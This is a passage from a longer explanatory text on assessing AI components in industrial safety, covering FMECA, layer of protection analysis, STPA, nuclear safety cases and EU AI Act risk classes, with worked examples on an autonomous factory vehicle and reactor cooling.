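A team that used only the guide words "no", "more" and "less" could easily miss this hazard, because the sensor delivers the usual amount of data. Researchers at the University of York had already chosen special guide words for a road vehicle's sensors in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities* (2022).

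The safeguards in this row are less convincing. At 1.5 metres a second, the vehicle would reach a person 3 metres away in two seconds. A remote operator has almost no chance of noticing the error and stopping the vehicle in that time. The worksheet has no column for the time available, so a team could list the override without considering whether anyone could use it in time.

In the FMECA, the highest score goes to a vision system that misreads its surroundings and may fail to detect a person. Chambers rates it 9 for severity, 5 for occurrence and 7 for detection:

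9 × 5 × 7 = 315

Contaminated training data comes next with 216, followed by a path planner that can't settle on an action (168) and an attack on the sensor input (160). The attack comes last although it has the highest severity, 10, and could hide a real obstacle, while the planner's listed effects are poor routes, erratic movements and longer journeys. The products help a team decide what to discuss first, but they don't measure risk, because a severity of 10 isn't twice as bad as a severity of 5.

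The scores also apply to only one deployment. If the same vehicle worked in a closed warehouse without people, a team might reduce the severity rating from 9 to 4. The score would then fall to 140, the lowest of the four, although the model would be just as likely to misread the vehicle's surroundings.

Chambers also draws a fault tree that traces a collision back to eleven basic causes. Insufficient or biased training data appears in two places in the tree, so analysts can see that faults that seem separate can have the same origin. This is harder to see in a worksheet with one row per fault.

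### Recalculating the vehicle's safeguards

Chambers then applies layer of protection analysis to the vehicle. In one scenario, drift causes a navigation error 0.1 times a year, and the target is at most 10⁻⁵ collisions a year. He counts four safeguards:

- an anomaly detector inside the vehicle (fails 0.1 of the time);
- a remote override by an operator (0.1);
- a separate collision avoidance system with lidar (0.01);
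- a hard-wired emergency stop button that an operator has to press (0.1).

The result is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁶, ten times better than the target.

The worksheet correctly describes the button as independent of the AI software. But if the same operator is responsible for the override and the button, the two count only once, like the two warnings to the reactor's operator. Chambers also notes that the anomaly detector could fail together with the main model if developers trained both on similar data, yet he gives it full credit in the calculation.

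The recalculation below is not part of Chambers's study. It uses his figures but withdraws credit from safeguards that may not be independent.

| Assumption | Calculation | Collisions a year | Compared with the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four safeguards are independent | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ | One tenth |
| One person serves both the override and the button | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 | 10⁻⁵ | Equal |
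| The detector also shares the main model's blind spots | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 | 10⁻⁴ | Ten times |

The last row assumes that the detector misses every navigation error caused by drift. If it misses half of them, the result is 5 × 10⁻⁵, still five times the target.

Most of the remaining protection comes from the separate lidar system. The worksheet lists it as using a different type of sensor, but the main AI component already uses lidar as well as cameras. The worksheet also describes the separate system as a "diverse AI system". If that system has no safety integrity level, an assessor would probably allow it only 0.1, which would make the result 10⁻³, a hundred times the target.

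In the other scenario, a person unexpectedly enters the vehicle's path 0.1 times a year. Chambers credits the anomaly detector (0.1), laser scanners (0.01), the separate lidar system (0.01) and a fence (0.1), and gets 10⁻⁷ against a target of 10⁻⁶. But if the person is already in the path, the fence has failed or there was a way round it. Without the fence, the result is 10⁻⁶, which equals the target. Once in ten years also seems rare for a vehicle that shares the floor with workers. If people step in front of it once a month, the result without the fence is 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, or 120 times the target.

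These corrections can be made by applying the existing rules more strictly, without new theory. Chambers himself concludes that companies cannot assume independence, because AI failures can spread across software boundaries. He presents the adapted methods as an initial step suited to simple AI systems, and he left out hardware faults and faults that cross between hardware and software.

### STPA on the same vehicle

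Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) treats safety as a control problem. According to Leveson's introduction to the *STPA Handbook*, accidents can result from unsafe interactions between components even if none of them has failed. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) lists four steps. Analysts define the losses they want to prevent, draw the control structure, identify unsafe control actions, and work out the scenarios that could lead to those actions.

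For Chambers's vehicle, the losses might be an injured worker, a damaged machine and a stoppage in production. One hazard is that the vehicle moves while someone is in its way. With a few assumed details, the control structure could look like this:

- The production manager decides how many vehicles each operator supervises, and receives figures on stoppages.
- The fleet software assigns routes, and receives the vehicles' positions.
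- The remote operator overrides and restarts vehicles, and receives alarms, camera pictures and radio messages.
- The AI component steers and brakes, and receives camera and lidar data.

Leveson explains that each controller acts on a process model, which is its picture of whatever it controls. The operator's process model is a mental picture of the factory floor. It can be wrong even if the operator is careful, for instance because a message was ambiguous.

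Analysts then consider four ways in which each control action can be unsafe:

| | Braking, by the AI component | Restarting after a stop, by the remote operator |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The vehicle drives into a person | The vehicle keeps blocking a fire exit |
| Given, but dangerous | Hard braking throws a metal part off the flatbed | The vehicle drives into a worker in front of it |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The vehicle brakes too late to stop | The operator restarts it before a worker has moved away |
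| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The brake releases while the person is still in front | Does not apply to a single command |

Some of the scenarios behind these actions are the same as in the HAZOP. The AI component may fail to brake, for example, because it takes a reflective floor for open space. But an operator could also restart the vehicle into a worker without any component failing:

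1. A worker kneels to pick up some bolts. The vehicle detects the worker and stops.
2. It is the fifteenth stop of the shift, and the other fourteen were for loose plastic wrapping.
3. A pallet hides the worker from the operator's camera. The operator asks over the radio whether the vehicle is clear, and a colleague beside a different stopped vehicle says yes.
4. The operator restarts the vehicle. For the first metre its software ignores nearby obstacles, as designed, so that it can drive away from whatever stopped it. It hits the worker.

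The radio and the software worked, the model detected the worker, and the operator followed the procedure by asking first. A more accurate model would not have prevented the accident. The company could require a worker to press a button on the vehicle before a restart, or keep obstacle detection on and let the vehicle creep forward.

Parts of this scenario come from experience with much larger vehicles. *Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining*, by Hassall, Seligmann and colleagues at the University of Queensland, records what mining staff said about driverless haul trucks. After an override, a truck travels some distance before its detection systems work fully. Several trucks may be stopped at once, so the control room could restart the wrong one. Frequent false stops can also make people complacent.

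STPA has also led researchers to safeguards outside the vehicle. In *Applying STPA on Mixed Fleet Factory Scenarios*, Berger, Buysse and colleagues (2025) examined collisions between mobile robots, people and factory equipment. They concluded that safe robot design is crucial, but that operating procedures and the routes chosen by the fleet software can also make the whole system considerably safer. In the example, the software could keep vehicles out of an aisle where somebody is working.

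The method has practical drawbacks. For a system with 20 control actions, analysts have to consider 80 combinations, and each unsafe one can have several causes. The analysis also doesn't estimate how often an operator will restart the wrong vehicle. Leveson defines risk by how well the controls enforce safety limits instead of by the probability of failures, so a company can't compare the result with a target of 10⁻⁵ a year.

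### A variable for people and organisation

Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *The Missing Variable*, try to add people and organisation to the risk equation itself. They start from a standard definition of risk as a set of accident scenarios, each with a likelihood f and consequences c, and add a factor for "socio-technical alignment":

R = STA × {⟨s, f, c⟩}

STA describes how well the AI system, the operators and the organisation work together. It can take any value above 0 and up to 2. A value below 1 reduces the risk, a value of 1 leaves it unchanged, and a value above 1 increases it. STA has three parts: technical (e.g. whether developers explain what the system does and where its limits are), human (the operators' competence and trust) and organisational (safety culture and training).

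Flehmig and colleagues apply the idea to a system for refuelling ships with liquid hydrogen. An AI component predicts whether leaking hydrogen will reach a flammable concentration within 200 seconds. The warning gives operators time to act before an automatic emergency shutdown, which would protect people but interrupt the refuelling. They compare a basic design with one that adds a monitor for the AI component and a check on its input data.

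By the usual calculation, the additions make the system safer because the AI component misses fewer leaks. The researchers argue that the additions could also make it more dangerous. Operators may not understand the monitor or know what to do when it disagrees with the AI component. The company would also need new procedures and training.

This concern is reasonable, but the traditional equation can already express it. Suppose the basic AI component misses 10% of dangerous leaks and operators fail to act on 10% of its warnings. The chance that nobody acts before the automatic shutdown is

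0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19

The additions reduce the misses to 2%, but conflicting messages lead operators to ignore 30% of the warnings:

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.3 = 0.314

The result is worse even without an STA variable. Flehmig and colleagues acknowledge that the usual equation can include such effects indirectly, but worry that analysts will neglect them. The new variable may be most useful as a reminder to look for these effects.

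STA is hard to defend as a number. The paper does not specify how to combine or weight its three parts. It says that data and expertise may be lacking, and that its case study, which has no measured values, does not validate the variable. The limit of 2 also seems too low, since the reactor's risk changed fivefold depending on whether the operator was alert or only watched. If an analyst has already raised the operator's failure probability to allow for poor training, multiplying by STA would count the same weakness twice.

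A generous score could even conceal a missing safeguard. For example, a company with a calculated risk of 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ would miss a target of 10⁻⁵. If it gave itself an STA of 0.6 for its good safety culture, it could report a risk of 9 × 10⁻⁶ and meet the target without changing anything in the plant.

### What analysts found with each method

The *STPA Primer*, an introduction to the method, claims that the causes found with STPA include all those found with other techniques and more. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, give reason to doubt this. They applied both methods to a car system that warns of collisions and brakes automatically. FMEA produced 21 hazards and STPA 22. Sulaman and colleagues count 13 hazards in common, 8 that came only from FMEA and 9 that came only from STPA. (Their detailed list has 11 in the last group,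 because two broad STPA hazards each correspond to two narrower ones from FMEA.)

STPA gave more detailed causes, particularly for delayed or missing signals between components. Neither analysis listed a hazard involving human error, perhaps because the car system had little human input. The study therefore can't show which method is better for a plant where operators supervise AI. It also covers only one system, and another team might have produced different lists with the same methods.

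Hassall and colleagues tested methods on work that involved people. In three one-day workshops in 2021, each with eight or nine participants from industry, mining staff analysed driverless haul trucks, an automated underground coal face and a remotely operated coal plant. They used four methods in the same order each time. HAZID is a guided discussion of what could go wrong. SAfER (Strategies Analysis for Enhancing Resilience) looks at how people might really make a decision, including by guessing, copying others or skipping a step. The other two were FMECA and STPA. Participants rated the methods from 1 to 5:

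| Method | Easy to learn | Effective overall |
|---|---|---|
| HAZID | 3.78 | 3.78 |
| FMECA | 3.63 | 3.70 |
| SAfER | 3.50 | 3.96 |
| STPA | 3.25 | 3.83 |

The effectiveness ratings are too close to show which method is most effective. They measure participants' opinions rather than hazards found, and the surveys after the haul truck workshop are missing. The fixed order of the methods could also have affected the ratings, because participants had already discussed each case at length before they reached STPA.

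The worksheets include possible human errors identified with four methods. With HAZID, the participants noted that a control room operator might wrongly override the system. With FMECA, they noted that somebody might restart the wrong truck. FMECA is meant for component failures, but they could record this error because they had listed human tasks, such as restarting a truck, in the column for component functions. With SAfER, they noted that people might assume a truck will follow the old wheel tracks. With STPA, they noted that a driver might select the wrong truck on the screen and then approach a different one on foot.

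This weakens the claim that the older methods can't reveal unsafe interactions. A HAZOP team could find the restart accident in the factory if it examined "restart" as a separate step and asked what would happen if the command went to the wrong vehicle. But Chambers's worksheet doesn't prompt the team to do this, whereas anyone who draws the control structure has to include the operator's commands. FMECA participants in the workshops also found it hard to focus on people instead of equipment.

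The mining staff already knew driverless operations well, so the workshops provide little evidence of how well the methods reveal hazards nobody has experienced. Some participants said that HAZID depends on knowledge of past events, which is a particular problem for a new system.

Hassall and colleagues found that no single method was sufficient and suggested combining parts of several. For the factory vehicle, a team could first draw the control structure, then apply the AI guide words to the model's inputs and outputs, and use layer of protection analysis to check whether the safeguards are sufficient. The control structure would also show that the remote override and emergency stop both depend on the operator.

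### When to repeat the assessment

A risk assessment describes the plant as it was when the team assessed it. Chambers recommends replacing one-off assessments with repeated ones throughout the AI component's life, with certain events triggering a new review. But he warns that both scheduled and triggered reviews can miss some risks that change over time.

Annual and event-triggered reviews can catch gradual drift too late. Suppose a model misses 5% of people, and the rate rises by one percentage point a month as the floor wears and the lighting ages. At the next annual review it misses 17%. No single event during the year would have triggered an earlier review, and a review triggered by an accident comes too late to prevent it.

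Leveson proposes to monitor the assumptions behind the design, because most accidents follow a planned or unplanned change that makes one of them false. Process companies often use leaks as a warning sign, but she argues that leaks would not have revealed the growing danger before the major accidents of recent decades. For the factory vehicle, the company could write down assumptions like these during the hazard analysis:

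| Assumption in the assessment | What would trigger a review |
|---|---|
| The floor is matt | New floor coating or cleaning product |
| One operator supervises at most four vehicles | A fifth vehicle, or a smaller night shift |
| Operators rarely restart a vehicle remotely | More than five remote restarts in a shift |
| The anomaly detector and the model have different training data | The supplier retrains either of them |
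| The vehicle carries cardboard boxes | A new load, such as metal sheets |

The trigger also helps determine how much of the analysis to repeat. A new floor coating mainly requires new tests of the sensors and the model. Adding a fifth vehicle doesn't change the model but affects the operator's workload, so the company would have to reconsider the restart scenario and how much risk reduction it credits to the override.

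Regular tests can prompt a review when a gradual change produces no visible event. Suppose technicians place a dummy in the vehicle's path ten times a week, and the company orders a review after two or more misses in a week. If the true miss rate is still 5%, chance alone will trigger a review in about 9% of weeks. If the rate has risen to 20%, the probability of a review is 62% in one week and 86% over two. Ten trials a week reveal a large deterioration fairly quickly, but a rise from 5% to 7% could go unnoticed for months. The test also measures only how well the vehicle detects the dummy, so it would not reveal that operators have stopped checking the camera before they restart a vehicle.

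## Safety cases for a particular use in a particular plant

A company that has analysed the hazards and tested the model still has to decide whether the results justify switching the system on. It sets out its reasoning in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated place. For instance, a supplier's tests might show that a camera model detects 98% of people, but the company has to explain in the safety case why that is enough for a particular bin lift, given its crew, streets and other safeguards.

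### From Piper Alpha to the 1992 regulations

Safety cases became a legal requirement in Britain's offshore oil industry because of the Piper Alpha disaster. On 6 July 1988, the day shift on this North Sea platform removed a safety valve from a pump's pipework and filled in a permit for the work. The information did not reach the night shift workers who later started the pump. Gas condensate, a light flammable liquid, leaked out and exploded, and the fires that followed killed 167 people. The fire pumps did not start automatically because the crew had switched them to manual control to protect divers. A list of the platform's equipment would not have shown that the valve information had failed to reach the night shift or that the fire pumps were on manual control.

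Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, recommended in 1990 that each operating company analyse the major hazards of its own installation and submit a safety case to the regulator. Until then, offshore law had relied mainly on detailed rules that applied to all platforms. The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992 put his recommendation into law. British nuclear sites and large onshore chemical plants already had to produce similar documents.

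### Claims, arguments and evidence

Many safety cases consist of claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the bin lift stops before it touches anyone". Evidence is a fact that supports the claim, such as a measurement showing that the lift stops half a second after someone enters the camera's detection zone. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. In this example, the argument might be that the zone extends half a metre beyond the lift, and the lift moves only 10 centimetres in half a second.

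This argument is wrong because it ignores the person's own movement. Like the worker who comes round a shelf beside the robot arm, someone walking quickly can reach the lift before it stops. The measurement is correct but does not support the claim. An assessor can find the mistake because the company has written down how it got from the measurement to the claim.

Large cases divide the main claim into smaller ones. Adelard used the following outline for trial safety cases in 2023, according to ONR and the Environment Agency's *Pilot of a regulatory sandbox on artificial intelligence in the nuclear sector*:

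- The company has defined the requirements for the system well enough.
- A system that meets these requirements is acceptably safe, secure and environmentally sound.
- The system meets the requirements when it goes into service.
- It will still meet them in future.

AI makes a safety case harder to write from the start. If nobody can fully specify what a person looks like, the requirements for detecting people will have gaps, and a system that meets all of them can still be dangerous.

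### Why the case rests mainly on the wider system

In the British nuclear industry, developers of conventional safety software show that they followed good practice at every stage, and independent specialists test and analyse the result. Adelard finds both parts of this case weak for AI. There is little settled good practice to follow, and following it would not prevent errors in the usual way, because developers can't trace a model's behaviour back through design decisions. Independent specialists are mostly limited to testing the model from outside, and good results on two similar inputs don't guarantee a good result on an input between them.

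This is why Adelard expects a company's justification to focus on the wider system. The company has to show that it has identified the hazards and addressed each one, and that the remaining risk is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

This does not fully solve the problem. Analysts normally need to know how each component can fail before they can identify all the hazards, and Adelard concedes that a trained model's opacity undermines any claim to have found them all. It helps if the model's output is simple. If the model only controls a valve, for example, analysts can examine everything the valve might do, from open to shut, without knowing why the model moves it.

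The company still needs some evidence about the model, because a system that fails safely but almost never gives the right answer isn't worth installing. Adelard wants the company to show that the training and test data are relevant to the use, trustworthy, and enough to cover the conditions in the plant.

Each of Adelard's three possible claims about AI failures needs different evidence, and one system may need all three, each for a different hazard.

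### Failure of the AI can be tolerated

To support this claim, the company lists every output the AI component can produce and shows that none leads to a hazard, even when wrong. A component that outputs one 16-bit number has 65,536 possible outputs, but one that outputs two has about 4.3 billion. As with hard limits, the claim is therefore realistic only if the outputs are simple or physically constrained.

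The claim fails if the safety case omits even one route to harm. For example, an operator might act on a diagnosis intended only for the maintenance log, or a change in the plant might make part of the permitted range dangerous.

Even if an AI component's failures cause no accident by themselves, showing that risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) also requires a comparison with the alternatives. Suppose a company replaces an ordinary early-warning alarm that detects nine in ten faults with an AI component that detects six in ten. A separate trip protects the plant from the faults that either one misses. But the trip now has to act four times as often, and the company could have avoided this at little cost by keeping the old alarm.

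### Other parts of the system prevent the hazard

Here the company accepts that the AI could cause a hazard and relies on a separate safeguard to stop it. The company needs evidence that the safeguard detects the problem, acts in time, brings the plant to a safe state, and does not share the AI's sensors or data. If the safeguard is a person, the evidence should include drills in which the AI gives wrong advice.

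A shared sensor, a late response or an inattentive supervisor, as in the fatal Uber crash, can invalidate the safety claim. In *AI Safety*, Habli and McDermid (2024) point out that AI has been linked to real harm even though most such systems were still being tested or only gave advice.

Another difficulty is that a safeguard needs a definition of failure. Adelard notes that an AI component may plan a good sequence of actions whose first steps look like a fault. An operator who stops the sequence halfway might leave the plant in a worse state than if it had finished or never started. The company therefore has to show that the sequence can be interrupted safely at any stage.

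### The AI reduces larger risks than it adds

The benefit might come from a new function, doing an existing task better, or removing people from danger. For example, a robot might inspect a radioactive cell that workers now enter. The company needs to estimate the risk with and without the AI, and should compare the AI with both current practice and the best conventional alternative.

The estimate also has to include recovery from failures. Suppose manual inspection injures someone in two of every 1,000 jobs. The robot exposes nobody while it works, but people have to go in and retrieve it when it breaks down, and three in 100 retrievals injure someone. If it breaks down once in 20 jobs, the risk per job is 0.05 × 0.03 = 0.0015, less than the 0.002 for manual inspection. If it breaks down once in ten jobs, the risk is 0.003, and using the robot is more dangerous than manual inspection.

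Other hidden drawbacks can defeat the claim. An AI component that detects faults earlier may cause so many needless shutdowns that the plant gains nothing. Several small automated vehicles may each do less damage in a crash than one large vehicle, but if they all run the same model, one error can affect all of them. Adelard thinks a marginal improvement on some inputs is unlikely to justify significant new hazards.

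### Two safety cases for one model

In this invented example, one pump sends 100 cubic metres of cooling water an hour to two reactors, A and B. Each reactor gets 50 and needs at least 40. An anomaly-detection model monitors reactor A's cooling for unusual flows, temperatures and pump vibration. Both reactors keep a conventional alarm and an automatic trip with separate sensors.

The company tested the model on records of 20 past cooling faults. The model detected 18, typically 40 minutes before the conventional alarm. A simple alarm on falling flow detected 12. The model gives three false alarms a week.

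The first safety case covers advice. Its main claim is that the model can safely advise reactor A's operators and that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

1. If the model misses a fault, the operators are no worse off than before. The alarm and trip don't depend on the model, and the operators still make their rounds. The evidence is the wiring diagrams, the trip's test records and the logs of the rounds.
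2. If the model gives wrong advice, the operators notice before they do any harm. They have time to check a gauge that is not connected to the model. The evidence is 30 varied drills with wrong advice and no harmful action, which supports a failure probability of at most 0.1.
3. The advice is worth having. The evidence is the 18 faults detected, compared with 12 for the simple alarm.
4. These claims will remain true. The company reviews misses and false alarms every month, and reopens claims 2 and 3 whenever the supplier retrains the model.

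The second case is for limited control. The model can now open reactor A's cooling valve without approval, which diverts up to 8 cubic metres an hour from reactor B to reactor A.

1. Every permitted valve position is safe for both reactors. At the limit, A gets 58 and B gets 42. The evidence is a flow calculation and a test at that position.
2. A separate limiter enforces the range. The evidence is its design and test records.
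3. Repeated movements do no harm. Adelard warns that slight noise in the inputs can make an AI output oscillate, so the limiter allows one movement every ten minutes. The evidence is a test with noisy signals.
4. The operators can see what the model has done and take over. The evidence is drills.
5. Control by the model is better than advice or an ordinary flow controller. The evidence is a trial of all three.
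6. These claims will remain true. The company reviews them after any change to the model, the pump or either reactor.

The first claim of the second case contains a mistake. If the pump wears and delivers only 90 cubic metres an hour, each reactor gets 45. The model detects the drop at A and opens the valve, so A gets 53 and B gets 37, which is too little. The model has correctly detected a fault and stayed within its limits, but it has taken cooling water from a reactor that needed it. The range is safe only if the pump delivers at least 96, because B then still gets 40 (half of 96, minus 8). The limiter therefore needs its own flow meter and has to block the valve movement when the pump delivers less than 96.

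In the advice case, the same fault would produce a message, and an operator with both flows on the screen could see that B was short of water too.

| Part of the advice case | What happens to it in the control case |
|---|---|
| Origin and quality of the training data | Carries over |
| Relevance of the training data | Needs a new argument, because the old records contain no valve movements by the model |
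| Alarm and trip work without the model | Carries over for reactor A, but the company has to add reactor B |
| 18 of 20 faults detected | Carries over only if the alarm threshold stays the same |
| Operators catch wrong advice | No longer applies, because nobody approves the movements |
| Better than a simple alarm | Needs a new comparison, with an ordinary flow controller |
| Monthly review | Carries over, with pump flow and reactor B added |

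The threshold would probably have to change. Three false alarms a week take the operators a few minutes each, but under limited control they would cause about 156 needless valve movements a year. If the company raised the threshold to avoid most of them, the model might detect only 15 of the 20 faults. The company could then no longer use the original test result, even though the model is the same.

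### The nuclear sandbox

Regulators have tried out such cases with companies before anyone asked for approval. ONR and the Environment Agency ran the 2023 pilot as a regulatory sandbox, where regulators and industry jointly work out what evidence a proposed use would need. They describe it as the first such sandbox in the nuclear industry worldwide. Adelard's trial cases covered two systems. One used AI and plant data to predict where defects would develop in structures and how they would grow. The other controlled robot arms in a glovebox, a sealed box for handling radioactive material.

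For the glovebox, the participants asked whether the arms could push hard enough to break the box, whether the system had a safe state, and whether a strong robot could change the shape of the nuclear material and so contribute to an uncontrolled chain reaction. These questions concern the box, the arms and the material, so the answers could differ for another glovebox with the same AI. Participants also struggled to list the AI's failure modes and to decide what reliability figures they could claim.

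The ONR and Environment Agency report recommends comparing AI with conventional technology, introducing it in phases, and analysing the hazards of each use separately. If a company moves an AI system to a new operation, it should assume the existing training data are no longer adequate.

A second sandbox, which ended in March 2026, went into more technical detail. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes two groups of AI uses that four nuclear companies proposed: examining X-ray-type images of welds, and helping to characterise and sort radioactive waste.

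For the welds, one model looks for defects and another decides which are serious enough to need action. A radiographer reviews all the serious ones but only a sample of the welds that the AI has cleared. The target is to detect 90% of serious defects, with 95% confidence. If both models have to be right about a defect and their errors are independent, each needs a success rate of about 95%, because 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.90. To show that the two models together meet the target, they must be tested on 29 varied serious defects without a miss, or 46 with one miss. This is a small test set for AI, but good manufacturing produces few defects to test on.

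Checking a sample of the welds the AI clears would not catch many individual misses. Suppose 100 of 10,000 welds have serious defects and the AI clears ten of them. If the radiographer checks 5% of the cleared welds, the chance of finding even one of the ten is about 40%. The developers trained and tested the models only on images with defects, so their tests can't show how often the AI would reject a sound weld.

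In waste sorting, the current manual process, which uses careful inspection and gamma-ray checks, has sent no items to the wrong place. The companies want to keep that record and work faster, but the AI detects only about 80% of the items it should. A separate gamma detector that doesn't use AI checks the items the AI has picked out. This can catch items picked out by mistake, but a safety case would also have to explain how the roughly 20% that the AI misses would be found.

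A lower standard can be enough for a system that gives advice. Another proposed system films drops of radioactive sludge to estimate how runny it is and advises how far to fill a storage container. The initial aim is to assess at least two drops correctly in every set of three, and a qualified person makes the final decision.

ONR found no fundamental reason why these approaches would be incompatible with current regulation, but said that safety will depend on the detailed design and context. Its findings are not a formal regulatory position. The project lasted seven months and aimed to speed up the use of AI, so it is better evidence of what a safety case must address than of whether these systems are safe.

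ONR and Adelard differ somewhat on when an update requires complete revalidation. Adelard expects almost any change to the training process to require it, whereas ONR says not every change does and recommends assessing the impact first. Both can be right if the change doesn't affect the model, such as a new display. After retraining, Adelard's position is safer because nobody can predict which of the model's answers will change.

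### Criticisms and replies

Leveson criticised safety cases in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), arguing that people who set out to show that a system is safe are prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what they already believe. In the valve example, engineers who want to prove the range safe might calculate the flows only for a healthy pump, whereas engineers whose task was to make reactor B overheat would soon try a worn one.

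A safety case failed to prevent the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod, which caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a careful safety case would have revealed the fire risk and prevented the loss. The people responsible had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and they treated the case as paperwork. The contractor, BAE Systems, had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified".

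AI could make this kind of paper compliance easier, because a language model can produce a complete and well-organised document about a plant that nobody has properly analysed. Adelard mentions writing safety cases among the possible nuclear uses of generative AI.

One response is to write counter-arguments into the safety case. Bloomfield and Rushby, in *Assurance 2.0* (2020), ask developers to look for "defeaters", reasons why a claim might be false, and to record how they dealt with each one. For the valve, the company could list a worn pump, a stuck flow meter and a change to reactor B. This makes known doubts harder to ignore, but the same people may still miss others.

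Independent reviewers may find more flaws, if they have time to examine the case and the authority to reject it. QinetiQ was the independent adviser on the Nimrod's safety case, and the review criticised it for approving the work without proper scrutiny. ONR says a separate team will assess any real application that follows from the sandbox, so the inspectors who helped develop an argument will not judge it.

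Companies can also update the case from operating data. ONR suggests that they start with strict controls, which they can relax once experience shows the controls are unnecessary. For example, a waste site might first have people check every item the AI sorts. If the AI correctly identifies 3,000 varied radioactive items without a miss, this is evidence that its miss rate is below 0.1%, and the site might reduce the checks to one item in 20. But the site would then have much less data for detecting a later decline in the AI's performance. If the miss rate rose to 1%, the AI would miss about 30 of the next 3,000 radioactive items, and the remaining checks would find only one or two of them.

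## How regulators take the deployment into account

A British nuclear site that wants to rely on an AI component for safety needs a safety case, which the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) can examine and reject. Most companies don't need a regulator's approval. A warehouse, for example, can buy camera-guided vehicles and switch them on the same day. The law influences such decisions in two main ways. Legislators can define categories in advance, as the European Union's AI Act mainly does, so that a supplier must meet certain requirements before selling a system for certain purposes. Or they can require every employer to keep work safe and leave each company to work out what this means for its own plant, which is the main approach in British health and safety law.

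### The case for categories

The best argument for categories is that they require somebody to check the system before an accident happens. Suppliers know before they design a product what they will have to prove, and buyers in Portugal and Poland get the same protection. The supplier, who knows the model and its training data, does most of the work. This helps firms like those in HSE's survey that may not have realised their camera systems contained a neural network.

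Regulators can also use categories to exempt harmless uses from strict rules. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) exclude most AI in thermostats, washing machines and televisions from the high-risk category, because a failure would usually cause only discomfort or higher bills.

### How the AI Act classifies a system

The AI Act places its main safety requirements on "high-risk" systems. Classification depends on the intended purpose, which the supplier (the "provider" in the Act) states in its instructions, technical documents and advertising. The company that uses the system is the "deployer". An industrial system can become high-risk in two main ways:

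- Products. The AI is a safety component of a product under EU product safety law, such as a lift or a pressure vessel, or is itself such a product, and that law requires an independent assessment of the product.
- Listed uses. The AI is a safety component in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

Chemical works, food factories and mines are not on the infrastructure list, so safety-related AI there generally counts as high-risk only if it is part of a regulated product.

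A safety component is one that is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or one whose failure would endanger them. A vision system that stops a robot when someone enters its cell qualifies because of its purpose. An AI component that saves gas in a household boiler has no safety purpose, but according to the European Commission it still qualifies if its failure could cause a fire or produce carbon monoxide. The same AI might not qualify if other controls in the boiler made its errors harmless. When a component is judged by the effects of its failure, the result therefore depends on both its function and the safeguards around it.

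Regulators give less weight to autonomy. The Commission's examples of safety functions include detecting abnormal behaviour and finding worn parts whose failure could injure someone, even if the AI takes no action itself. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, a law firm's summary of the draft, human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk. This is sensible because people in experiments often followed wrong advice.

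The line is harder to find for infrastructure. *Recital 55* of the Act describes safety components there as systems that directly protect the infrastructure, or people's health and safety. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a web page of examples, treats these systems differently:

| System | High-risk? | Reason given or implied |
|---|---|---|
| Finds anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load, stability or shutdown | Yes | It supports critical functions |
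| Finds anomalies in grid data for a person to check | No | It only adds to the information for a decision |
| Warns the control room of a coming outage | No | It is one precaution among several |
| Predicts maintenance needs on a gas pipeline | No | Other safety systems work independently |

The first three systems all give information to a person in a control room. An operator who receives an outage warning may switch loads in response, which is also a decision about load and stability. A supplier could therefore describe much the same software in a way that makes it high-risk or in a way that does not.

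The Commission's reasoning about the outage warning is also incomplete. It points out that a false warning does not create an outage, but it does not mention that operators may come to rely on the system and miss outages it fails to flag.

### Exemptions under Article 6(3)

Even a listed use can escape high-risk status if the system poses no significant risk of harm. Article 6(3) allows this if the AI does at least one of the following:

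1. It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting maintenance reports by type of equipment.
2. It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, e.g. the wording of a report.
3. It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a person's assessment unless somebody reviews it properly.
4. It prepares material for an assessment, for instance by translating documents.

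The exemption covers neither systems that profile people nor safety components of products. The supplier decides whether its system qualifies, but must document its reasons and register the system. The law firm Gowling WLG calls the exemption narrow in its analysis *EU AI Act*.

The exemption for AI systems that pose no significant risk is even narrower in industrial safety. A model that sorts old maintenance reports may well qualify. But if engineers use the same sorting to decide which pressure alarm to investigate first, a wrong result could delay the response to a real fault, and it becomes difficult to argue that the model poses no significant risk.

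### One model in three uses

Suppose companies in the EU use the same person-detecting camera model for three purposes.

| Use | Class | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Counting people in an office for a weekly report | Not high-risk | No high-risk requirements |
| Blocking the bin lift on a refuse lorry | High-risk, as a safety component of machinery | The Machinery Regulation from January 2027, with added AI requirements by August 2028 |
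| Guarding the perimeter of a power station | High-risk, as a listed use | The AI Act itself, from December 2027 |

A system's risk class changes with its use. If the office manager used the camera to evaluate individual employees' work, the system would become high-risk under the Act's separate rules on employment. If the power station mounted its camera on a robot that patrols set routes, the system might no longer be high-risk. The Commission's examples exclude a patrol robot in a heating plant from the high-risk class because it can only detect problems, although a perimeter camera may also only detect intruders.

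Like the usage levels in TR 5469, the classes do not show how bad an accident would be, so the supplier's risk assessment has to cover that.

### Human oversight and deployers' duties

The supplier of a high-risk system has to manage the system's risks, check its data, keep technical records and show that it is accurate, robust and secure. Supporters of the first view want similar evidence.

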